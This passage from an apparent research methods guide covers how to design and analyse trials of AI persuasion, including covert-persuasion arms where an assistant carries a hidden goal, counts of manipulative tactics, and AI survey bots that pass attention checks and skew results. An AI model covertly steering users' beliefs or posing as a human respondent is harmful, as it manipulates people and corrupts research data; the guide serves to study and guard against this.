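People donated about 15p more of their £1 bonus on average with AI than with canvassers. The share who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with AI, and those who gave donated 12.9 percentage points more of their bonus. Only the comparison of everyone assigned to each persuader is fully randomised, because the AI's donors probably include some people who would have given a canvasser nothing. People also give away a windfall more easily than money from their own account, and the effect was no longer detectable when participants made a new donation decision months later.

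### When attitudes and behaviour come apart

The fundraising study cites earlier evidence that attitudes can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which AI tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Anyone who agreed then had to enter their name and email address on a separate website, and only completed signatures counted. Compared with a neutral chat, persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

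The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The two effects had a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the later experiment. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. With only 15 data points, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The eight strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict.

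A more convincing result is that telling the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for raising support for the petition, but produced the fewest signatures. A trial that compared the prompts only on attitudes would have misled a campaign that wanted signatures.

The two effects also appeared in different people. Attitudes moved mostly among those who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. A trial that measured only attitudes could therefore miss an AI that gets sympathisers to act. Researchers concerned about changes in behaviour should measure them, even if that requires a larger sample.

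### Demand effects

Demand effects are hardest to rule out when participants know what a trial is about. Moore and colleagues told participants in advance that they would have a persuasive conversation with an AI and report their beliefs repeatedly, so participants already knew most of what the trial was about. The control group answered the same kind of question after discussing something else, but it had only nine participants.

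In a trial that compares covert and overt persuasion, demand effects may differ between arms because an overt conversation makes the purpose of the survey easier to guess. This could explain part of the tenfold gap that Kalla found between the two.

Researchers can make the purpose harder to guess by placing the policy questions among many unrelated ones. They can hide it better by asking the questions in a separate survey, with a different name and design, that they present as a general opinion poll. They then match the answers to the trial's records without telling participants until the debriefing.

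Real stakes also discourage participants from answering just to please the researchers, because doing so costs them money. A stake of a few pence doesn't remove the problem entirely. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a desire to please the researchers also can't easily explain an effect that is still present months later.

### Consistency pressure and ceilings

If participants answer the same question before and after a conversation, they may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which makes persuasion look weaker than it was. The earlier question can also make persuasion look stronger if it gets people thinking about the topic and makes them more open to arguments about it.

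To measure this, researchers can randomly choose some participants in each arm to skip the first survey. The figures in this invented example are mean support at the end.

| | Persuasion | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked before and after | 56.0 | 52.0 | 4.0 |
| Asked only afterwards | 57.5 | 52.0 | 5.5 |

The first survey reduced the measured effect by 1.5 points, but a difference between two effects is hard to estimate. If half the participants skip the first survey, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect. Researchers lose further precision because they have no starting answers to adjust for among those who skipped it. Most trials do better to keep the first survey and wait several weeks before asking again, by which time people will have forgotten their exact answers.

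A ceiling effect occurs when people start too close to the top of a scale to register the full effect of a treatment. An AI that would otherwise raise support by ten points can raise it by only five in someone who starts at 95 out of 100. In the 2026 experiments on policy attitudes, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial support and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a ceiling effect may explain part of the difference.

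The petition experiments were especially prone to ceiling effects because they measured support on a seven-point scale. Supporters had answered 6 or 7, so they could rise by one step at most. This could have explained why they signed more without becoming more supportive, but after a robustness check, Hackenburg and colleagues did not attribute the pattern to ceiling effects.

The best remedy is to choose a question on which most people start near the middle. Rescaling the answers is less satisfactory. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. That rule makes it possible to record a change in people who start near the end, but it also counts a move from 96 to 98 as a success and not one from 60 to 79.

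### Whether people end up closer to the truth

If a chatbot persuades someone to drop a false belief, a measure of movement alone would treat that as influence to worry about. Researchers can avoid this by asking for probabilities on claims they have already checked. The Brier score measures how far each answer is from the truth:

Brier score = (*p* − *x*)²

Here *p* is the probability the person gives, and *x* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. The score also rewards honesty. A person who privately believes a claim has probability *q* expects a score of

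*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Researchers can therefore pay people for low scores without encouraging them to exaggerate.

In this invented example, an assistant argues for a subsidy for home insulation.

| Claim | Truth | Probability before | Probability after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulation usually cuts heating bills | True | 60% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
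| The subsidy would pay for itself within a year | False | 30% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Both beliefs moved 20 points towards the assistant's side, which corrected one error and created another. The average score rose from 0.125 to 0.145, so the person became slightly less accurate overall. In a real trial, researchers would compare the average final score between arms.

The list needs true and false claims on both sides of the argument. If every claim that favours the subsidy is true, an AI that makes people believe anything good about the subsidy will appear to have educated them. This kind of score cannot show whether supporting the subsidy is correct, because that depends partly on values.

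Participants' impressions of accuracy can't replace checking the claims. In the 2026 experiments on policy attitudes, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

### Counting manipulative tactics

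Akbulut and colleagues also searched their transcripts for other manipulative cues: false promises, social pressure, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception or the information around them. The prompt that produced more cues did not change more people's minds on policy, and no cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

One possible reason is that the labels are unreliable. When Akbulut and colleagues compared them with human labels, the language model that counted the cues was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult cases. Experts' agreement was 0.15 with the model and −0.05 with laypeople, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Noisy labels weaken any correlation, so a study could easily miss a real link between a cue and persuasion.

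Another explanation is that manipulative language isn't what changes most people's minds. Shen and colleagues applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation or deception to their 1,035 conversations. Nearly all the resulting scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.05 with how far people's beliefs moved. A general rating of persuasiveness had a somewhat stronger correlation of 0.14.

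Some of that movement was chance, which no detector could have predicted. But GPT-4o's predictions, based on the conversation and the person's starting answer, had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual change. The starting answer alone may account for part of this correlation, since extreme answers tend to move back towards the middle.

Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that a tactic works. Moore and colleagues found that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion, both in 32 conversations and in 750 debates from an earlier study. As with appeals to guilt, the AI may have used this tactic when people were already resisting. To find out what a tactic does, researchers have to randomise which tactics the AI may use.

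### Asking during the conversation

Moore and colleagues' PersuasionTrace system asks people to rate their belief from 0 to 100 after every message from the AI. This shows when someone's view changed, which surveys before and after the conversation can't do. In the cluster where beliefs moved a lot, they shifted sharply early on, drifted partly back and then settled. Such a record could show, for example, whether a long conversation changes beliefs any further after the first few minutes.

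But answering the same question after every message may change people's answers. Moore and colleagues note that it might encourage people to settle on one answer. To check, researchers can randomly assign participants to answer either after every message or only at the start and end, then compare the two groups' final answers. Asking after every message suits overt conversations best, because participants in a covert trial would learn from repeated questions about the policy exactly what to watch for.

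### The outcome in the example trial

The primary outcome in the example trial (invented, with illustrative numbers) is a four-item index of support for the side the assistant favours. Participants rate two statements for that side and two against it from 0 to 100. The researchers reverse the scores on the two opposing items and average all four. The index has an SD of 25 points, so the smallest shift that matters for the trial's claim, 2.5 points, equals 0.1 SD.

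The questions appear in what looks like a general opinion survey, which also asks about several other policies and never mentions the assistant. Participants complete it before they first use the assistant and again after the six weeks.

The researchers choose an attitude as the primary outcome because the claim is about users' views. They also record three secondary outcomes:

- how certain participants are of their answers;
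- probabilities for true and false claims about the policy, to show whether people became better or worse informed;
- whether people sign a real petition on the policy, with versions for and against on offer to everyone.

Offering both petitions avoids hinting at the side the researchers care about. The researchers ask about the assistant last. They don't track beliefs during conversations, because even one question in the assistant's window about the policy could reveal the hidden goal.

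## Participants, random assignment and sample size

In the example trial, the smallest shift in people's answers that matters is a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting a shift that small takes thousands of participants, who must use an assistant for six weeks and then answer a survey three months later. Where researchers recruit affects whom the result applies to, how many participants drop out, and how many recruits are bots.

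### Where to find participants

| Source | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paid research panel | Supplies thousands of people within days, and researchers can contact them again | Many members are practised survey-takers, and some let AI answer for them |
| Existing chatbot users | They already bring everyday requests to an assistant | They also use other chatbots, and the result leaves out newcomers |
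| National sample drawn from addresses | The average applies to a whole country | Each person costs far more to recruit, and many may barely use the assistant |
| People at higher risk | The trial tests the people the threat model is about | They are hard to find in large numbers and need more protection |

Random assignment keeps the comparison between arms fair wherever researchers recruit participants, but the size of the effect depends on who takes part. Suppose AI persuasion moves daily chatbot users by four points and everyone else by one. The average effect would be 2.8 points in a sample with 60% daily users, but only 1.6 points in a country where 20% of people are daily users. Researchers can reweight the result if they asked about chatbot use beforehand, but they can't correct for traits they didn't measure.

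Many people on survey panels use chatbots. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,500 workers on Prolific, a platform where people take part in studies for pay, and about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. Quotas can make a panel sample more like the population. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* set quotas for sex, age and party among its British participants. However, people who take surveys for money may still differ from others of the same age and party.

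Existing users' AI use outside the trial may be less of a problem than it seems. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over time, reran its analyses adjusting for how often participants used AI elsewhere. No effect of the experimental conditions gained or lost significance at the 5% level. But how often people use AI doesn't show whether they asked another chatbot about the trial's topic.

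Researchers can screen a large panel to find people at higher risk. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* measured susceptibility to persuasion with a 30-item questionnaire, which participants completed after their conversations. Researchers who recruit or compare people by susceptibility should measure it before assignment, because arguing with a chatbot might change how persuadable people think they are.

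### Differences between countries

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India through crowd-work platforms. They compared the countries on four outcomes in each of three subject areas. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while results in those two countries differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. On health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

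These tests pooled the AI arms with the card arm, so they compare how often people in each country acted, regardless of whether they had talked to the AI or read the cards. Suppose 50% of Indians sign a petition after talking to the AI and 45% after reading the cards, while the British figures are 35% and 30%. The signing rates differ by 15 points between the countries, but the AI's effect is five points in both.

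The topics also varied by country. One Indian policy question was about replacing farm subsidies with cash payments, and the Indian investment funds were different. Akbulut and colleagues are right to warn against assuming that a result from one country holds in another. But the 22 significant differences are weak evidence that AI is more or less persuasive in India. To show that, researchers would have to estimate the AI's effect separately in each country, preferably on the same topic, and compare the estimates.

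### AI respondents in paid panels

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an autonomous program that completes surveys, using OpenAI's o4-mini for reasoning. It answers as an invented person with a set age, education, home state and party, and it stores its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. The program made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at standard attention checks. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also declined nearly 98% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the American Constitution exactly.

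For experiments, the AI respondent's ability to guess the hypothesis is a bigger problem than its pass rate. Westwood gave it a study of whether people are less willing to support a military strike on a democracy. It guessed the expected result in over 84% of trials, and its answers fitted that result 22 percentage points more often than the original human participants' answers did. In a second study, on welfare, the difference was only three points.

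If 5% of the participants in each arm were programs whose answers exaggerated the effect by 22 points, they would add 0.05 × 22 = 1.1 points to the estimate, nearly half the example trial's margin of 2.5 points. If the persuasion had no effect on the programs' answers, they would instead shrink a four-point effect to 3.8 points. Exaggeration is more likely in the overt arms, where the hypothesis is easier to guess.

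Westwood showed what such a program can do but did not establish how often people use one. To save time, he generated most of the answers without the simulated mouse and keyboard, so we can't tell from the pass rate whether a panel's technical checks would have caught the program.

Evidence on how often people actually use AI to answer surveys is more reassuring, though much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not written by a human, but around 16% of 400 from a 13th company. Prolific paid for the study and made the detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates his case by treating separate risks as one; one of them works for Prolific, and another used to advise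 it. Some apparent bots are people, and the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes survey-takers who hide which country they are in and a trade in worker accounts.

Real participants who ask a chatbot for help are a more ordinary problem. Sehgal and colleagues observed this directly in the chat histories and Prolific records that 408 weekly ChatGPT users shared with them. Of these users, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but they had used it for only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. Twenty-one people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

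That 1% may underestimate AI assistance in a long trial. The researchers didn't see the use of other chatbots, and they left out tasks of more than two hours, although assistance was more common in longer tasks. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text does not screen. The detector would therefore not screen the example trial's main outcome, which consists entirely of ratings.

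A multi-week panel has some defences that a ten-minute survey lacks:

- Before choosing a panel, researchers can ask how often it rechecks members' identities, how many surveys they take and whether they log in from the country where they registered. Westwood would treat a provider that won't answer as high-risk.
- They can verify identity before assignment and again at the final survey. Some honest people will refuse, and the data need careful protection.
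- Weeks of records can reveal patterns, such as pasted messages, implausible typing speeds or logins from several countries. Removing a few people can help a lot. Without the 21 heaviest users, the rate of assistance found by Sehgal and colleagues fell from 1.0% to 0.4%.
- Recruiting by post from address lists makes it impractical to run a bot for a single survey, but it costs more.

Trick questions are a weaker defence against AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants but only 17% of AI agents passed a video check, though Westwood reports that models pass such checks easily. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) found that different models struggle with different checks, so a question that stops one model may not stop another. Harder puzzles also shut out people with less education or weaker English.

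However researchers screen for bots, they should write the exclusion rules in advance and apply them without knowing which arm each participant is in. Otherwise, they might be more likely to mistake a participant who bluntly contradicts the assistant for a bot in one arm than in another.

### Assignment within blocks of baseline belief

Participants answer the first survey before software assigns them to an arm. Even with random assignment, luck can leave the arms unequal at the start. With 1,072 people per arm and an SD of 25 points, the difference between two arms' average starting support has a standard error of

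25 × √(2 / 1,072) ≈ 1.1 points

About one trial in 20 would therefore begin with a gap of more than 2.1 points, almost as large as the effect the researchers are looking for.

Blocking prevents most chance differences in starting support between the arms. The researchers divide the 0 to 100 scale into bands, such as 40 to 50, and the software assigns people within each band in groups of four. Of the first four people to enrol with starting support between 40 and 50, one goes to each arm in a random order, and the same happens with the next four. Staff must not see the order, because anyone who knows which arms the first three people in a group joined can predict the fourth.

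In a trial of this size, adjusting for starting support in the analysis would remove most of the imbalance. But blocking takes almost no extra work, and it helps more in small subgroups, where large imbalances are more likely to arise by chance. Researchers can also block on one other trait, such as previous chatbot use, but blocking on many would leave most groups of four incomplete.

### When conversations are not independent

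Simple sample-size formulas assume that participants' errors are independent, but conversations with the same human persuader break this assumption. In the policy study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 canvassers held 975 conversations, or about 51 each. If one canvasser were unusually persuasive, all of that person's conversations would tend to show above-average persuasion.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between persuaders. When each persuader holds *m* conversations, the variance of the arm's average grows by a factor called the design effect:

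design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

If the ICC were 0.02 (an invented value), the canvassers' design effect would be 1 + 50.3 × 0.02 ≈ 2.0, so their 975 conversations would give about as much information as 490 independent ones. Adding conversations by the same 19 canvassers would help less and less, because the effective sample size could never exceed 19 / 0.02 = 950. It would help much more to add canvassers.

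Topics cause the same problem if each one appears in only one arm. If every topic appears in every arm, as in most persuasion experiments, a topic's general popularity cancels out when researchers compare the arms. The average effect still depends on which topics they chose.

The example trial has no human persuaders, and each participant gives one answer per survey on the same policy. Its sample size therefore does not need to be multiplied by a design effect, provided that the researchers recruit only one person per household.

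### How many people the trial needs

Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect that exists. The invented example trial is designed to have 90% power to detect an effect of 2.5 points, its margin for the smallest effect that would matter for the decision.

With *n* people in each arm, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2 × SD² / *n*). Much of the variation in final answers was there from the start, and researchers can remove it by adjusting for baseline answers. If baseline and final answers have a correlation of *r*, the adjustment removes a share *r*² of the variance:

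standard error = √(2 × SD² × (1 − *r*²) / *n*)

A two-sided 5% test counts an estimate as significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect, so for 90% of them to pass that threshold, the true effect must lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it:

margin = (1.96 + 1.28) × standard error

Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2(*z* for significance + *z* for power)² × SD² × (1 − *r*²) / margin²

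where the two *z* values are 1.96 and 1.28. The SD is 25 points throughout this table.

| Comparison | *r* | Effect to detect | Completers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for baseline | – | 2.5 points | 2,102 |
| End of exposure | 0.8 | 2.5 points | 757 |
| 12 weeks later | 0.7 | 2.5 points | 1,072 |
| 12 weeks later | 0.7 | 1 point | 6,699 |

The correlation is lower at 12 weeks because people's views change over time. Both correlations are assumptions that researchers should check against earlier surveys on the same policy.

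The 12-week survey needs more people, so it sets the size of the trial. If 25% drop out, the researchers must recruit 1,072 / 0.75 ≈ 1,430 people per arm, or 5,720 across the four arms. Linegar and colleagues got 4,385 of 5,432 voters back for a second survey, a loss of 19% in under a month. The example trial's last survey comes 18 weeks after its first, so 25% may be optimistic. If 40% dropped out, 858 people per arm would remain and power would fall to about 83%. Recruiting more people doesn't correct the bias that arises when different kinds of people leave each arm.

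A 2.5-point shift would take far more participants to detect if it occurred only among the people the assistant tried to persuade. If the assistant tried to persuade 40% of its users, the average shift across the arm would be one point. Detecting that would again require about 6,700 completers per arm, or some 8,900 recruits.

### Why "nothing lasted" is hard to show

With 1,072 completers per arm, the trial has only about a 25% chance of detecting a true one-point effect at 12 weeks. It would therefore be a mistake to report a nonsignificant result as evidence that the effect had vanished. If the assistant initially moved people by 2.5 points, a one-point effect would mean that 40% of the shift remained.

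An estimate of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 1.5 points. That interval would rule out a lasting effect as large as the margin, but it would not show that nothing lasted. If an overt conversation had first moved people by nine points, the same interval would show that most of the shift had gone.

The problem already affects published results. A month after a single session, Kirk and colleagues measured a 0.9-point difference in belief that AI is conscious, which is compatible with either no lasting effect or a small one.

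### The main regression model

The researchers fit the same model to the answers at the end of exposure and at 12 weeks:

final answer = *a* + *b*₁ × hidden goal + *b*₂ × one overt conversation + *b*₃ × weekly overt conversations + *c* × baseline answer + band terms + error

Each arm's term is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else, so all three arms are compared with the ordinary assistant. The coefficient *b*₁ is the intention-to-treat effect of the hidden instruction. The band terms account for how the software assigned people. The standard errors should allow the spread of answers to differ between arms, because persuasion may move some people much more than others.

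Analysing each person's change from baseline would be simpler but less precise. It amounts to setting *c* to 1, although people with extreme first answers tend to move back towards the middle. At a correlation of 0.7, this analysis would need 1,261 completers per arm instead of 1,072. Minutes of use and number of arguments heard do not belong in the model, because the assigned assistant may have affected both.

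Trials with several persuaders, or several conversations per participant, need a statistical model that accounts for repeated observations of the same persuader or participant. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 16,088 conversations with 4,055 participants, an average of about four each. Their model adjusts for baseline attitude and topic, and includes random intercepts for persuaders and participants. These intercepts allow each persuader and participant to have a different typical outcome, and the model estimates how much those outcomes vary.

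### Which subgroups the sample can support

A trial large enough to detect an average effect is usually too small to compare that effect between groups. If *p* is the share of participants in a subgroup, the smallest difference from everyone else that the example trial can detect with 90% power at 12 weeks is

2.5 / √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

| Share in the subgroup | Smallest detectable difference in effects |
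|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points |
| 25% | 5.8 points |
| 10% | 8.3 points |
| 5% | 11.5 points |

Detecting a 2.5-point difference between two equal halves would take four times as many people. Researchers who are mainly worried about a vulnerable tenth of users should recruit many more people from that group or run a separate trial.

Testing many subgroups also produces false positives. With 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 traits and corrected for multiple testing. After the correction, AI's lead over human persuaders varied significantly only with starting attitude and knowledge of the issue. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more.

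The example trial's researchers name two subgroup analyses in advance, by starting support and by whether people already used a chatbot daily. In each, they test directly whether the effect differs between the subgroups. Suppose the hidden goal moves daily users by 2.4 points and the other half of the sample by 1.6. The first effect would be significant and the second would not. But the 0.8-point difference between them has a standard error of about 1.5, so the trial would give no good reason to think that daily users are easier to persuade.

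## Following up: how long changed beliefs last

The example trial tests whether changes in belief last, so its most important survey comes 12 weeks after people stop using the assistant. By then, they have read the news, talked to friends and forgotten much of what the assistant told them, and some have stopped replying to the researchers.

### Comparing the arms at every survey

People's answers keep drifting between surveys, so the control arm matters as much at follow-up as it did the first time. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, piloted a questionnaire on psychology myths, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. When people rated the same statements twice, ten days apart, their two sets of ratings had an average correlation of only 0.73. The effect at follow-up is therefore the treatment arm's mean answer minus the control arm's, both from the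 follow-up survey.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* shows what can go wrong otherwise. Its 53 participants each discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgement and four with a neutral one, and 47 of them rated the scenarios again about two weeks later. These are the average scores on its index of movement:

| Conversations | Straight afterwards | 14 to 16 days later |
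|---|---|---|
| With the persuasive chatbot | 0.087 | 0.158 |
| With the neutral chatbot | −0.020 | 0.030 |
| Difference | 0.107 | 0.128 |

The persuasive chatbot's score nearly doubled, but the neutral chatbot's score also rose, so the difference between them grew by only about a fifth. The study reports that the persuasive chatbot's influence strengthened over the two weeks. However, the published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.00 to 0.25 for the later difference, so the effect could just as well have shrunk.

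### The retention ratio

The usual summary of durability is the retention ratio:

retention ratio = effect at follow-up / immediate effect among the same people

The immediate and follow-up effects need to be compared among the same people, because those who come back may have reacted differently in the first place. In a hypothetical trial, persuasion moves participants by an average of six points. The two thirds who return for the follow-up had initially moved by eight points, and the rest by two. If the effect among those who return is now four points, half of it has survived (4 / 8). Dividing by the original six points would give 67% and make the persuasion look more durable than it was. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this in both their 2025 and 2026 experiments by recalculating the immediate effect among people who answered both times.

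The ratio also becomes very unstable when the immediate effect is small. Suppose 1,072 people per arm answer both surveys, as the example trial plans, and exactly half of the estimated effect remains at 12 weeks.

| Immediate effect | Effect at 12 weeks | Retention ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 points | 4.5 points | 50% | 35% to 65% |
| 2.5 points | 1.25 points | 50% | −14% to 108% |

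The intervals assume a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the two estimates. The second result is compatible with the effect having vanished or fully lasted. If the immediate effect isn't statistically significant, the interval around the ratio is unbounded. Kalla's covert effect of 0.034 SD was probably too small for a retention ratio to be informative.

Even when an effect is moderate, the ratio can be very uncertain. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.02 after 14 days among 400 participants, whose readiness to accept that they might be wrong had risen by 0.187 points relative to control. The confidence interval for the change between the two surveys is about 0.09 points either way, half the size of the effect, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.5. Researchers should report the follow-up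 effect in points, with its interval, and use the ratio only to describe it.

### What earlier follow-ups found

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the most durable effect among the larger studies. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, then discussed it for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Control participants talked to the AI about a neutral topic. In the first study, the conversations reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control did. Over the next two months, belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points (−2.2 to 2.3).

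Effects on policy attitudes have faded much faster. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in one of their 2025 experiments after a month. In September 2026, they also recontacted everyone who had talked to an AI or a human persuader in their 2026 experiments, 5 to 10 months after the conversations.

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a thesis from the University of Waterloo, had a longer fixed follow-up schedule than most studies. Participants discussed legal kidney markets or free trade with a GPT-3.5 chatbot and gave their views straight afterwards, then again 1, 7 and 18 weeks later.

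| Study | Interval | People followed up | Effect at first, then later | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | 2 months | 86% of the conspiracy believers | 16.8 points, no detectable change | About all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, first chat | 1 month | British adults who answered both times | 8.8, then 3.2 points | 36% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, second chat | 1 month | British adults who answered both times | 9.0, then 3.8 points | 42% |
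| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 2,782 of 4,055 across all arms (69%) | 12.9, then 1.9 points | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | The same 2,782 | 7.3, then 0.4 points | 5% |
| *Durable attitude change using active processing* | 18 weeks | People who had talked to GPT-3.5 | Still present with all arguments pooled | Some |
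| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | 14 to 16 days | 47 of 53 (89%) | 0.107, then 0.128 on its index | 120% |

The 14% is calculated from unrounded figures. The 36% and 42% are the same in the preprint of the 2025 experiments and the version accepted by *Science*. Only one group kept about half of the effect: people who read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Their shift fell from 6.1 to 3.0 points.

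Conversation began almost three points ahead of the written message, but a month later its lead was about 0.1 points. Corbett and Tangen found the same pattern when 375 people who believed a psychology myth either discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read a textbook-style correction or had a neutral chat. The AI's lead over the textbook-style correction remained after ten days but was gone by two months, though both still did better than the neutral chat. From the first survey alone, researchers would have overestimated how much conversation adds in the long run.

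We can't tell from the 2026 re-survey whether AI persuasion lasts longer than human persuasion. AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than people (0.5 to 2.4), but its immediate effect had also been much larger. If we treat the immediate effects as exact, AI kept between 3% and 26% of its effect, and human persuaders kept between −15% and 26% of theirs. Hackenburg and colleagues also didn't preregister this follow-up.

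Human persuasion can last longer than it did there. Broockman and Kalla's 2016 field experiment on door-to-door canvassing found that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. This doesn't show that people persuade more durably than AI, because those canvassers met voters face to face and asked them to think about their own experience of being judged, while the persuaders in 2026 typed arguments about policy to strangers. A fair comparison would give an AI and a human the same topic, medium and follow-up.

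If the feared harm is a single act, such as a payment or a vote, persuasion can cause it without changing minds for long. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on these later donations, and the difference between them was 1.4 percentage points (−2.2 to 5.0), down from 14.7. But the charity had already received the first donations.

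In the Waterloo thesis, a chatbot used utilitarian, deontological (duty-based), emotional or narrative arguments. Only the narrative arguments still had a detectable effect at seven weeks, but this is weak evidence that their effects last longer. The effect of all four types together was still detectable at 18 weeks, so the other three probably hadn't stopped working by week seven. More likely, each group was too small to show a modest effect on its own. The thesis also found no significant evidence that the type of argument changed how persuasive the chatbot was.

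Changes in certainty may last for a different length of time than changes in attitude. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik had GPT-4 reinforce, challenge or neutrally discuss people's political views, using a nationally representative sample of 1,293 adults who took part in both waves. GPT-4 lowered confidence in beliefs by about four points, and the effect persisted 10 to 21 days later. It raised confidence less reliably. Researchers should therefore repeat the certainty questions at follow-up, even if attitudes have returned to where they were.

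### Half-lives and a lasting part

It is tempting to turn these shares into a half-life, the time an effect takes to fall by half. If it always loses the same proportion per month, then

share left after *t* months = 2^(−*t* / half-life)

and so

half-life = *t* × ln 2 / ln(1 / share left)

Assuming exponential decay, the effect of the 2025 policy chats had a half-life of about 0.7 months (0.693 / 1.022), since 36% of it remained after one month. In the 2026 re-survey, 1.9 of 12.9 points remained after ten months, which gives a half-life of about 3.6 months (10 × 0.693 / 1.915). Ten months is the median time since the conversation for most participants, but the conversations with canvassers were about five months old. The 3.6-month estimate is also very uncertain, because the interval around the 1.9 points allows half-lives from two to five months.

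No single half-life fits both results. With a half-life of 0.7 months, the 12.9-point effect would have fallen to less than a thousandth of a point after ten months. With a half-life of 3.6 months, 83% of the effect would have remained after the first month, more than twice the share Hackenburg and colleagues found.

A curve in which part of the effect never fades can fit both:

share left = *L* + (1 − *L*) × 2^(−*t* / half-life of the rest)

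Here *L* is the share of the initial effect that lasts. If *L* is 15% and the rest has a half-life of half a month, 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 36% of the initial effect remains after one month and 15% after ten.

| Curve | 1 month | 2 months | 12 weeks | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 0.7 months | 36% | 13% | 6% | 0% |
| Half-life of 3.6 months | 83% | 68% | 59% | 15% |
| 15% lasts, and the rest has a half-life of 0.5 months | 36% | 20% | 17% | 15% |

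The good fit is not evidence for the third curve, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can nearly always pass through two points. A mixture of people who forget at different speeds would also produce a steep fall followed by a slow one. An average of 15% could mean that everyone kept a little of their shift or that about one person in seven kept all of it.

The two points also come from different experiments. Both asked about British policies and averaged three answers on a 0 to 100 scale, which makes them easier to compare. But the 2025 follow-up covered only GPT-4o, while the AI persuaders in 2026 were mostly newer models, all told to rely on information. The debaters had also picked the 2026 issues because they expected to argue them well. If the effects of the newer conversations faded more slowly, they may still eventually disappear entirely. To find out, researchers would have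 to survey the same participants at least three times after the conversation.

Subject matter seems to make as much difference as time. The third curve predicts that a fifth of an effect remains after two months, but Costello and colleagues found that about all of their effect on conspiracy beliefs remained. Perhaps people who learn that a specific piece of evidence is false have little reason to change back, whereas people who hear a case for a tax soon come across the case against it. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two kinds of belief in one trial. Whatever the reason, researchers planning a trial on policy should not assume that its effects will last as long as those on conspiracy beliefs.

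### People who don't come back

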